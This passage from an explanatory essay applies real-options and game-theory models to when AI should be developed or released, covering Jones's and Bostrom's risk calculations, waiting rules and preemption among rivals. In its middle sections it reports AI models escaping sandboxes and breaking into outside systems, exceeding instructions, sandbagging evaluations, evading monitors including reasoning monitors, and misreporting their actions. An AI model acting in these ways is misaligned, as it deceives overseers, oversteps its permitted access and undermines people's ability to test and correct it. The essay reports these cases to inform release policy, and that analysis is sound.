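An AI that immediately provided infinite consumption would raise welfare from 325 to 7/0.02 = 350. The highest acceptable risk of extinction would then be 1 − 325/350, or about 7 percent. If the AI also halved the death rate, welfare would be 7/0.015, or about 467, and the acceptable risk would rise to 30 percent. The table shows his results for other cases.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
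|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer lives matter so much because they are the same kind of benefit as avoiding extinction. Extra consumption adds less and less to utility, but in this model an extra year of life is worth as much as the year before it, apart from discounting.

Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable extinction risk, depending on whether AI extends lives. In the case with infinite consumption and γ at 2, reducing the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points lowers the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent if AI does not extend lives, because the planner places more value on the future that extinction would destroy. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because the planner also gives more weight to the extra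 years that future people would live.

Jones acknowledges that his models treat the death of 10 percent of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. Each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases, but many people think extinction is worse, and counting it as worse would lower the acceptable risk. His models also leave out research that makes AI safer, and he notes that delay may be the better choice until the risk stops falling.

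That last omission can change the decision, because the second model, like the ordinary net present value rule, compares acting now only with never acting. Suppose γ is 2, AI would bring infinite consumption and halve the death rate, and the risk is 20 percent. Adopting now is worth 0.8 × 467, or about 373, and never adopting is worth 325, so adoption passes Jones's rule. But if ten years of safety work would reduce the risk to 5 percent, waiting would be worth about 418.

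Houlden's 2024 extension of the model includes a choice of how long to pause. A 2025 correction to its code revealed cases in which some pause is best. These models also assume that society can decide collectively about AI, which *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* calls "a big if".

### Deaths during a delay

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a more permissive conclusion by counting only people who are already alive. He expects that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, could cure diseases and reverse ageing if it worked as intended. Because about 170,000 people die every day, he compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

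His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, the latter figure being the life expectancy of someone who kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If p is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. The figure depends heavily on the assumed medical progress. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be one in three.

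The 97 percent figure comes from a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom then allows for delay, during which safety research reduces the risk but people continue to die. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ the rate after a successful launch and s the rate at which research reduces the risk. His formula implies that society should launch when the risk has fallen to

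p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s).

At that point, the lives that further safety work would be expected to save no longer exceed those that further delay would lose. With m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400, the formula gives these waiting times in years:

| Risk if launched today | Research cuts risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 |
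| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 |

Waits are short when research is very slow, because delay gains little, and when it is very fast, because most of the risk reduction happens soon. They are longest when the risk is high and research needs many years to reduce it. If research cut the risk by only 1 percent a year, society would launch at a risk of 69 percent.

The assumed death rate overstates the early harm from delay. A rate of 1/40 means that 2.5 percent of living people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day among about 8.2 billion people is less than 0.8 percent a year. The model gets the average lifespan right but has too many people dying in the early years. At today's actual death rate, and with research that cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, p* would be about 6 percent instead of 19 percent. A society facing a 20 percent risk should then wait roughly a decade instead of eight months,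 though somewhat less because the present population will age.

Discounting future years of life at 3 percent extends Bostrom's eight-month wait to about 2.6 years, because it gives less weight to the distant years that superintelligence might add. If life after launch is also twice as good, the best choice under the same formula is to launch immediately.

Bostrom allows for risk aversion by making each additional year of life worth less than the one before, with a curvature of 0.26 taken from health economics. This lengthens most waits, but the effect is limited. Even in the simplest model, it would lower the acceptable risk only from 97 to about 93 percent. Jones's much higher values of γ apply to consumption, not years of life, so they do not contradict Bostrom's figure. In both Bostrom's and Jones's models, the acceptable risk is high mostly because AI is assumed to greatly extend people's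 lives.

### Whose welfare counts

The choice to count only existing people matters more than any of these adjustments. For a planner who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival, the main drawback of delay would be the chance that something else, such as a war or pandemic, destroys humanity first. She would not count each ordinary death against delay.

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) considers such a choice. Bostrom summarises its rule as waiting until the rate of safety improvement falls to the yearly background risk. If background risk is 0.1 percent a year and research cuts the AI risk by 10 percent a year, society should launch when the AI risk is about 0.9 percent. Starting from an AI risk of 20 percent, that means waiting 29 years. With the same rate of progress, Bostrom's calculation for existing people gives a wait of eight months. Even so, Binder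 was surprised by how easily accepting risks of a few percent could be rational, and notes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future people and treats the interests of existing people as mostly their own well-being. Many people would refuse a large risk of extinction in exchange for the chance of a thousand-year life. Haggstrom also argues that nobody should take such a risk without consent, and proposes requiring the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's calculation adds up benefits whether or not people consent to the gamble.

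In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit pointed out that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the paper's focus on existing people as a complete moral view, but that it may be one component of a better one. He added that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for parents an earlier one. This answers the part of Kulveit's objection about children, but no similar concern favouring an earlier launch offsets the wish for humanity to continue. In a preface to the online version, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that the best date overall depends on factors he has not covered.

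Other participants questioned the list of possible outcomes. One argued that a failed launch could leave many people in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death. If the bad outcome were as bad as 1,400 years of life are good, the acceptable risk in the simplest model would fall from 97 to about 49 percent.

Another asked why Bostrom gives so little attention in his main calculations to medical advances that do not need superintelligence. He accepts that such advances would justify a longer wait. He writes that it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years. He thinks progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far, but does not estimate the chance of a breakthrough.

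People alive today would also disagree about the best date. A sick 80-year-old may have no later chance to benefit, whereas a healthy 20-year-old can wait for a safer launch. Bostrom argues that giving priority to people who are worse off favours an earlier date, since the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time left. Someone who thinks a person has had a full life by about 70 would give more weight to the young and prefer a later date. Bostrom rejects that view, arguing that old age would be far more attractive if people stayed healthy.

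### Where in development a pause is worth most

In his more detailed models, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once a sufficiently capable system exists, because researchers can then study the system and use it in their work. The best policy in these models is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on the speed-up, which he assumes rather than estimates. It also requires developers to keep the system contained during the pause, and a developer that pauses alone may lose its lead to a competitor.

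He also considers a version in which the risk is unknown and tests provide information about it. The risk at the start of the pause has one of seven values between 1 and 99 percent, all equally likely. A new test happens each time research cuts the risk by another 20 percent, and the system's chance of failing equals the current risk. Society updates its estimate after each result, then launches or continues to wait. These tests can identify a very dangerous system but are poor at distinguishing a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

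Society does better by basing the launch date on test results than by fixing it in advance, because it can launch early after repeated passes and later after repeated failures. In most of Bostrom's cases, the expected delay is short but greater than zero. The gain from testing is also small, partly because he assumes that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

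## When one developer should release an AI model

A developer can keep a model's weights private, let its own staff use the model, give access to a few outside testers, host it for the public, or publish the weights. Some of these choices are easier to undo than others, and starting with a more reversible one leaves the others open. The comparison below assumes that no rival would publish a similar model in the meantime.

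### How far a developer can undo a release

| Form of release | What the developer can still stop | What may be permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | All use, by shutting the model down | Damage the model does outside the company during training or tests |
| Access for selected testers | Each tester's access | Whatever testers have already learned or built with the model |
| Hosted access | All use through the developer's servers | Harm that users have already done, and dangerous answers they have kept |
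| Open weights | Only its own distribution of the weights | Every copy, including versions that others have altered |

Even internal use is not fully reversible. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week later. Shutting the models down would not undo the intrusion.

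In September an OpenAI agent in training that was supposed to work offline got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. Being able to stop a model is worth much more to a developer that notices trouble within minutes than to one that needs a week.

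Speed also matters for hosted access, because withdrawing access does not undo earlier harm. For example, a criminal who has learned of a software flaw from the model will still know about it.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, "it's impossible to contain access", as Pierre Stock of the French developer Mistral put it in CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*. Nobody can cut users off either, which many of them value. An analyst comparing open weights with hosted access should therefore allow for both a larger benefit and a larger possible loss from open weights.

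The ranking reflects what the developer can undo, not how much harm each form of release does. A hosted service with millions of users could do more permanent harm in a week than a published model that few people have the hardware to run.

### A waiting rule for the release example

The earlier calculation assumed that the test would end after exactly a year, but developers often cannot tell how long it will take to determine whether a model is dangerous. The next example, also with invented figures, allows for this uncertainty.

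Suppose decisive news arrives at a hazard rate of 10 percent a month, so the average wait is ten months. Each month of delay reduces the value of the release by 2 percent, or about 21 percent over a year, twice as much as before. When the news comes, the developer publishes a safe model and withholds a dangerous one.

Let W be the value of waiting. Each month, delay takes away 2 percent of W. There is also a 10 percent chance that the news arrives and the developer can make an informed decision, which is worth 0.95 × 100 = 95 on average. W stays the same from month to month only if the loss equals the expected gain:

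0.02 × W = 0.10 × (95 − W).

Solving for W gives

W = 0.10/(0.10 + 0.02) × 95 = 79.

Releasing now is worth 45, so the developer should wait. It should keep waiting for as long as no news arrives, because a month without news is no evidence about the danger in this example and leaves the developer with the same choice.

To see what the result depends on, let p be the chance of danger, G the gain from a safe release, L the loss from a dangerous one, λ the hazard rate of news and c the monthly cost of delay. Waiting is better than releasing now if

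p × L > (1 − p) × G × c/(λ + c).

The left side is the expected loss that decisive news would let the developer avoid. The right side is the expected benefit lost through delay, which in the example is one-sixth of 95, or about 16.

With a 5 percent chance of danger, it is therefore better to wait whenever the possible loss exceeds about 317. A developer following the net present value rule would release the model at any possible loss below 1,900, and so would release it too early when the loss is between these two figures.

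The case for waiting weakens as news takes longer to arrive. With a loss of 1,000, waiting is better than releasing now only if the developer expects the news within about 56 months. If each month of delay reduced the value of a later release by 5 percent instead of 2, the limit would be about 22 months.

Real tests are rarely decisive. Suppose the test never fails a safe model but catches only a share q of dangerous ones, and the developer publishes any model that passes. The expected value of that policy, before allowing for delay, is

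95 − 50 × (1 − q) = 45 + 50q.

With an average wait of ten months, the developer keeps ten-twelfths of this. The value of waiting then exceeds 45, the value of releasing now, only if q is above 18 percent. This minimum q rises by 1.8 percentage points for each extra month of expected waiting. The table gives the value of waiting for other cases.

| Average wait for the result | Test catches 25% of dangerous models | Test catches 50% | Test catches all | Smallest share that justifies waiting |
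|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 56 | 69 | 93 | 2% |
| 3 months | 54 | 66 | 90 | 5% |
| 10 months | 48 | 58 | 79 | 18% |
| 24 months | 39 | 47 | 64 | 43% |

A quick test can be worth running even if it misses most dangerous models, but false alarms make waiting for a test less worthwhile. A ten-month test that catches half of dangerous models is worth waiting for only if it fails fewer than about 17 percent of safe ones.

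The developer could also offer hosted access while the tests continue. Suppose hosting a safe model brings its full benefit, so the developer loses nothing by keeping the weights private. A dangerous model may still do some permanent harm before the developer withdraws it. If this harm would be 100, hosting is worth 95 − 0.05 × 100 = 90, which is better than private testing at 79. If the harm would exceed about 317, private testing is better.

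Some users need their own copy of the model, so hosting may bring only part of the benefit. If it brings half, the developer should accept no more than about 158 of permanent harm. Hosting is therefore a good intermediate step only when harm builds up slowly enough for the developer to notice and stop it.

### When the ordinary rule is enough

With a possible gain of 100, a possible loss of 1,000 and decisive news at 10 percent a month, the right choice depends on the chance of danger as follows:

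- Below about 1.6 percent, the developer should release now.
- Between 1.6 and about 9 percent, releasing has a positive expected value but waiting is worth more.
- Above about 9 percent, releasing has a negative expected value.

In the last case, where the chance of danger is 20 percent, publishing the weights is worth 80 − 200 = −120, which is reason enough to refuse. An opponent of release who argued from option value instead would needlessly have to show that the tests would reveal something. Option value still matters in deciding whether to go on testing the model or abandon it.

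Option value changes a developer's decision about release only if release looks worthwhile. This is probably common, since a developer would rarely finish an expensive model that it expected to do more harm than good.

### How little developers know about the inputs

The range from 1.6 to 9 percent is narrow compared with the uncertainty about how dangerous a new model is. An assessor who puts the chance at 1 percent would publish, and one who puts it at 10 percent would refuse. There is no long record of similar releases to show which of them is right.

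The share of dangerous models that a test catches is also hard to measure, because there are few models that everyone agrees are dangerous. Researchers can instead tell a model to hide its abilities and see whether the tests expose it. OpenAI ran such experiments on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when the company pushed it to evade monitoring. It could also sometimes evade the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

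Some of these monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Astra controlled this reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to write anything incriminating in it. OpenAI stresses that the findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall to violate safety restrictions. The results suggest that the share caught could be close to zero for a model that was both dangerous and inclined to hide it, though they are not evidence that Astra hid anything on its own initiative.

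Tests of similar behaviour can also give opposite results. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given very hard tasks would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none.

According to Mint, the UK AI Security Institute reported later in September that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on, in simulations. Both findings may be correct, because the situations differed. But a developer that relied only on the first test would have been too confident that the newer model stayed within its limits.

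A model's training data may also include a test's answers. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because of this risk, OpenAI made a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and used two previously unknown flaws.

Running more tests helps only if they miss different dangerous models. Two tests that each catch half of dangerous models will together catch three-quarters if their errors are independent. If both tests miss the same models, the second adds nothing, and running it may delay the release and make the developer more confident without making the release much safer.

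### What past delays revealed

OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a model that writes text, was an early attempt to learn from each release before making the next. In February 2019 the company published only the smallest of four versions, citing concerns about malicious uses such as fake news. It published two larger versions in May and August and the largest in November. Between releases, it wanted to see whether people misused the smaller versions and whether software could recognise text the model had written.

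OpenAI had some of this information by the time it published the largest version of GPT-2. It said that it had found no strong evidence of misuse and that its detector recognised about 95 percent of that version's text. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had also shown that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. Each earlier release was irreversible, but it exposed only a smaller model to misuse while OpenAI learned about the larger one. This method may fail to reveal misuse that only the larger model is good enough for.

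In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, reported on whether the government should restrict open-weight AI models. It considered their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to that of closed models and other existing technology. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out for the future, and advised the government to collect evidence and prepare to act on it.

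This advice keeps open the choice to restrict future models. But waiting also has permanent effects, as it does with carbon dioxide, because the government cannot recall weights that developers publish in the meantime. Evidence of what models can do has since become much stronger, at least for cyberattacks. The 2026 releases give less evidence about marginal risk, because a developer's tests of its own model do not show how much harm people would have done without that model.

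OpenAI briefly delayed GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its safety rules. OpenAI defines this level partly by whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company expanded its tests and slowed development until it had suitable safeguards.

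OpenAI delayed the release partly to find out whether Astra was that capable, and it had the answer in less than four weeks. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also found a way to give an ordinary user's account full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI announced on September 1 that Astra met the threshold, and released the model two days later.

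OpenAI had also used the time to strengthen its safeguards. In one set of tests, where people or programs try to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI also made the most dangerous abilities the easiest to withdraw. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would have them at first. The extra checks may interrupt legitimate security work, which is one drawback of a cautious release. But because OpenAI hosted the model, it could still respond to later evidence such as the UK institute's findings.

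Better safeguards can justify a delay even if the developer learns nothing. If safety work reduced the chance of danger in the release example from 5 to 2 percent, the value of releasing would rise from 45 to 78. If each month of delay reduced that value by 2 percent, it would be worth waiting up to about 27 months. This gain comes from making the model safer, so it is not quasi-option value. An outsider who knows only how long a delay lasted cannot tell how much of the benefit came from learning.

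GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of a test changing a decision. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved the release after internal tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also tended to exceed its instructions without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

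Here OpenAI did not need a special delay to learn of the problem. Its usual tests found it before the planned release date, and the company acted on the results. Holding the model back also deprived users of relatively little, only the improvement from one version to the next, because OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra. Mint reports that the new model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

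Mint's headline said OpenAI had paused the release, whereas Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, called it a cancellation. The loss from withholding the model depends on which is right. A developer that corrects the faults and releases the model later loses only the benefits of the months in between.

Mistral released its Large 4 model in stages. On October 6, 2026, it opened a preview on its own servers, where it monitored use and automatically blocked malicious requests. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* describes a second, private service that let leading cybersecurity organisations and state authorities examine the model's cyber abilities in more depth. The private version had fewer safety barriers, according to CNA's *France's Mistral announces new AI model*. Mistral planned to publish the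 weights on October 27 but published them on October 29.

ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reported that Mistral would release the weights once security tests were complete, so the preview could in principle have shown that the model was too dangerous to publish. Mistral later said that testing with governments and companies had helped improve the model's performance. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, it also acknowledged that the model could make real attacks easier and said it had adapted the safeguards accordingly. The preview seems to have affected the model and its safeguards more than the decision to release it.

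Mistral announced the publication date before outside testers reported their results. If no result could have changed its plan, the three weeks had no quasi-option value, however much Mistral learned. Its public statements do not show whether a bad enough result would have stopped the release, and a two-day slip is weak evidence either way.

The testers also began with an earlier version of the model. The Russian-language article *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) reports that Mistral trained it for another three weeks, which the company says improved its coding and defensive cyber abilities. The article adds that the protections on Mistral's servers do not automatically carry over to copies that people run themselves. Mistral reports that the model refuses 96.6 percent of malicious requests, the highest share among open models. But the licence lets users train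 the model further, which can remove such refusals.

A longer wait would have delayed any benefit to defenders. Guillaume Lample, a co-founder of Mistral, told Journal du Net that some customers have little or no access to closed models and so cannot use them to defend themselves. ITPro reports Mistral's claim that Large 4 solved 93 percent of the exercises in Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, while GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because it refused parts of the work.

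However, Mistral could have offered the less restricted hosted version to more of these defenders while keeping the weights private. The main drawback of a longer preview would then have been that defenders had to use Mistral's servers instead of their own copies. Testers could have spent the extra time on the version that Mistral actually published.

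## Rivals who may act first

The waiting rule for a single developer changes if a rival may publish a similar model first. Suppose whoever publishes first takes the whole benefit, and each developer bears the losses from its own release. The second assumption excludes disasters that harm everyone. So far, the 100 and the 1,000 in the release example have been gains and losses to society. From here on they are the developer's own, because society would get the same benefit from a rival's safe release.

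### A rival with a fixed hazard rate

As before, decisive news about the danger arrives at a hazard rate of 10 percent a month, and delay takes away 2 percent of the value of waiting, W, each month. The rival publishes at a hazard rate of η a month, and W then drops to zero. W stays the same from month to month if

(0.02 + η) × W = 0.10 × (95 − W),

which gives

W = 9.5/(0.12 + η).

The rival therefore has the same effect as a higher monthly cost of delay. Releasing now is worth 45, so it is the better choice when η is above about 9.1 percent, meaning the developer expects the rival to release within about 11 months.

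The second column of the table shows the value of waiting when the chance of danger is 5 percent. The third shows the chance of danger below which immediate release is the best choice.

| Expected time until the rival's release | Value of waiting | Release now if the chance of danger is below |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 79 | 1.6% |
| 24 months | 59 | 3.7% |
| 12 months | 47 | 4.8% |
| 6 months | 33 | 6.1% |
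| 3 months | 21 | 7.2% |
| 1 month | 8 | 8.3% |

As the rival gets closer, the limit in the last column approaches but never exceeds the ordinary rule's break-even point of about 9.1 percent. A fast rival can erase the value of waiting, but the developer can still decline to release and lose nothing. With a 20 percent chance of danger, publishing is worth −120 whether the rival is a month or ten years away, so the expectation that the rival will release anyway does not give this developer a reason to publish at an expected loss.

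The 11-month limit depends heavily on the assumption that the second developer to release gets nothing. If the second developer could still get half of the benefit, immediate release would be better only if the rival were within about five or six weeks of releasing. If the second developer could get more than 57 percent, waiting for the test results would be better however fast the rival was.

*Strategic investment under uncertainty* (Chevalier-Roignant, Flath and colleagues, 2010) describes random entry of this kind as an early way of adding competition to real options, and notes that it does not explain why competitors enter when they do. A rival also has a reason to wait, and its best entry date depends on when it expects the first developer to act.

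### Fudenberg and Tirole's preemption game

Preemption means acting earlier than one otherwise would to keep a rival from acting first. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies it among firms choosing when to adopt a new technology. The model has no uncertainty, but firms still have a reason to wait because the technology gets cheaper.

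Steg (2018), in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*, gives figures for this game. The cost of adopting, scaled to start at 100, falls by 8 percent a year, and the interest rate is 2 percent. A firm earns nothing before it adopts, 3 a year while it is the only adopter, and 1.2 a year once both firms have adopted. All values below are discounted to today.

The solution starts with the follower, the firm that adopts second. By waiting a year, it saves about 10 percent of the cost, 8 from the falling price and 2 from interest, but forgoes a profit of 1.2. It should adopt when the cost has fallen to 12, after about 26.5 years. Following is then worth 28.3.

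If the leader were sure that the other firm would not adopt first, it would compare the same saving with a yearly profit of 3. It would adopt when the cost was 30, after about 15 years, and leading would be worth 35.8. In Jennifer Reinganum's 1981 model, firms adopt at staggered dates like these because they commit to their dates in advance.

Without commitment, the second firm would rather adopt shortly before year 15 and become the leader itself. The first firm would then want to adopt even earlier. Each move to an earlier date makes leading less valuable, because the leader pays more for the technology. The process stops at about 7.2 years, when leading and following are both worth 28.3. Before that date, each firm would prefer the other to go first.

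One firm therefore adopts after 7.2 years and the other after 26.5. The leader has a longer monopoly than a secure leader would, but it pays 56 for the technology instead of 30, so it loses the advantage of 7.5 that a secure lead would have given it. Fudenberg and Tirole call this rent equalization, and show that it holds for two firms but not, in general, for more.

They also found that preemption need not happen if the gain from it is small enough. In a second set of Steg's figures, both firms earn 0.6 a year with the old technology, a firm loses this income if the other adopts first, and a sole adopter earns only 2.2. If both adopt together, they do best by waiting about 35 years, which is worth 41.9 to each. A firm that adopted first could make at most 41.0, so neither has a reason to if it trusts the other to wait.

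The early race is still possible with these figures. If each firm expects the other to adopt early, one will adopt after about 13 years, and both will end up with 35.2. Each will lose 6.7 only because of what it expected the other to do.

### Uncertainty about the prize

Weeds (1999), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, adds uncertainty. Two firms can each start a research project, and the first to make the discovery gets a patent worth π, while the other gets nothing. The patent's value fluctuates like the project value in McDonald and Siegel's model. Once a firm has started its research, discovery also occurs at random, with a fixed hazard rate.

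If the first firm to invest won the prize immediately, two identical firms would each try to invest before the other, until the project barely broke even. The option value of waiting would disappear, and the ordinary net present value rule would be correct. In Weeds's model, some option value remains because research takes time, so the firm that starts second may still win. Starting to train an AI model is like entering this research race, while publishing a finished model is closer to taking the prize immediately.

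In Weeds's examples, each project costs 1 to start and 0.4 a year to run. The interest rate is 5 percent, a firm's chance of discovery is about 20 percent a year, and the patent's value is not expected to grow. A firm with no rival would break even at a patent value of 3.25. The table shows the values at which firms invest.

| Volatility | Leader | Follower | A single firm with no rival | Both firms together |
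|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.48 | 5.25 | 5.20 | 6.80 |
| 30% | 4.11 | 6.48 | 8.12 | 10.6 |

With a volatility of 15 percent, the firms cannot both wait until 6.80, because at some point before then each would gain by starting alone. The leader therefore starts at 3.48, only 7 percent above the break-even value. A single firm would have waited until 5.20.

With a volatility of 30 percent, there is also an equilibrium in which both firms wait until the patent is worth 10.6, whereas a single firm would start at 8.12. They wait because each knows how the other would react. If one firm began research at a patent value of 7, its rival would follow at once, since 7 is above the follower's threshold of 6.48. The first firm would have started an expensive race too soon and gained no lead. If it began below 6.48, it would lead for a while, but that lead is worth less than waiting for a better time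 to start.

The joint threshold is higher than the single firm's because two firms in a race pay for two projects but can win only one patent. Weeds compares the firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack because the others will follow anyone who sprints early.

Weeds's argument that firms will choose the equilibrium in which both wait is less secure. The race, in which one firm starts at 4.11 and the other at 6.48, remains an equilibrium at the higher volatility. Weeds sets it aside because both firms do better by waiting, and calls such defensive investment "somewhat irrational". But a firm that distrusts its rival has a good reason to start early. Steg adds that some well-known models of this type, though he does not single out Weeds's, assume waiting is the best choice in places where this was never fully checked.

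Weeds's published version (2002) compares the result with the best plan for two cooperating firms, instead of with a single firm. It also finds that competing firms can delay longer, because each fears starting a patent race. According to Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues, the cooperative plan is to start one project first and the other later. Competing firms cannot easily follow this plan, because the second firm would not wait.

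Whether firms race or wait depends on how long a leader's advantage lasts. *Real Options and Game Theory* (Weeds, 2002), a preliminary article for managers, distinguishes advantages that end when the follower arrives from those that persist, for example because customers find it costly to switch suppliers. Preemption is likely if the advantage persists or if the leader's move discourages the follower. If the advantage is temporary and the follower reacts quickly, a firm may prefer to wait. An AI developer whose lead would last only until a rival published its own model has less to gain from hurrying than one that would keep its users after the rival published.

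### When more uncertainty speeds up the first move

In the standard investment model, greater uncertainty always raises the threshold for investing. *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?* (Mason and Weeds, 2005) shows that greater uncertainty can lower the threshold for the firm that invests first (the leader) if that firm benefits when the follower invests. This can happen with a communication network, which becomes more useful to its first members as others join.

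Fear of preemption makes the leader invest as soon as leading is worth as much as following, rather than at the date it would prefer. Greater uncertainty raises both values, and if it raises the value of leading by more, the two become equal sooner.

For example, suppose the project costs 100 and the interest rate is 4 percent, with no expected growth. The follower earns 80 percent of what a sole investor would earn, as do both firms if they invest together. The leader's income rises by half when the follower arrives. Mason and Weeds's assumptions then imply that the leader invests when the project, valued as if no follower would ever come, reaches these levels:

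| Volatility | Leader's threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 10% | 94 |
| 20% | 96 |
| 40% | 105 |

Without uncertainty, the market never grows, the follower never invests, and the leader invests only if the project pays for itself. At 10 percent volatility, the market may grow enough to attract the follower, so the leader accepts an apparent loss of 6 for the chance of a higher income later. At high volatility, uncertainty has its usual effect of delaying investment, because the follower requires a much higher value before it invests and the option to wait is worth more.

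Mason and Weeds add that greater uncertainty can bring the first investment forward by switching the firms from investing one after the other to investing together, or the reverse. The result matters less for developers who mostly take users from each other, because a follower then reduces the leader's income.

### Rivals whose costs are unknown

The models so far assume that each firm knows its rival's costs and can work out its rival's investment threshold. In *Real Options and Preemption under Incomplete Information*, Lambrecht and Perraudin (1999) assume that each firm knows its own cost but only the range of costs its rival might have. The first to invest takes everything. One of their examples is Wal-Mart, which opened discount stores in towns too small to support two.

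Let H be the percentage chance that the rival invests when the project's value rises by 1 percent to a new high. With b as in the earlier formula for a single investor, the threshold becomes

cost × (b + H)/(b + H − 1).

With b at 2, as in the first worked case, an H of 1 lowers the threshold from twice the cost to 1.5 times, and an H of 3 lowers it to 1.25 times. With several similar rivals, the firm adds up their values of H, so ten rivals, each with an H of 1, together lower the threshold to about 1.09 times the cost. The threshold always lies between the break-even level and the level for a firm with no rivals.

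A firm that doesn't know its rival's cost retains some of the value of waiting, because the rival may turn out to be slow to act. Two identical, fully informed firms would compete that value away.

The firm also learns about its rival's investment threshold as it waits. Each time the project's value reaches a new high and the rival does not invest, the firm knows that the threshold must be higher still. This makes the firm's own opportunity more valuable, but the opportunity becomes worthless if the rival invests first.

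Under this formula, a firm that believes H is 3 when it is really 1 will invest when the project's value reaches 1.25 times its cost, instead of waiting until it reaches 1.5 times. Similarly, if two AI developers each overestimate how close the other is to a release, both may publish earlier than they needed to.

### Odd and even numbers of firms

Bouis, Huisman and Kort (2006) show in *Investment in Oligopoly under Uncertainty* that when identical firms enter a new market one after another, not every additional competitor brings the first investment forward.

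If a third firm can enter, the second knows it will eventually share the market with two others. The later the third firm enters, the longer the second has only one rival, so the sooner the second wants to enter. This shortens the first firm's monopoly, so the first firm enters later. Bouis and colleagues call this alternation the accordion effect.

The next table applies their formulas to firms that compete by choosing how much to produce, again with b equal to 2. Each firm earns 44 percent of a monopolist's profit when two are active, 25 percent when three are, and less as more enter. The second column values the project as if the first firm would keep its monopoly forever. The third shows what each firm can expect to gain, allowing for later entry. Both columns show values per 100 of cost.

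| Number of firms | Project value at which the first firm enters | Expected net gain of each firm at that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 |
| 2 | 129 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 147 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 138 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 143 | 0.6 |

The first firm enters later with three firms than with two, and earlier with four than with three. The differences shrink as the number of firms grows. Bouis and colleagues remark that someone who wanted the market to open early would prefer an even number of competitors.

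With a third firm, the first firm enters at 143 instead of 129 because it needs more income at the start to make up for the competition that will follow. The value of waiting, shown in the last column, still falls steadily as firms are added, and almost none remains with five firms.

The pattern also has an exception. If the second firm would enter early enough, the first two firms enter together, and the first entry may then come earlier with three firms than with two.

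### Waiting to learn from a rival

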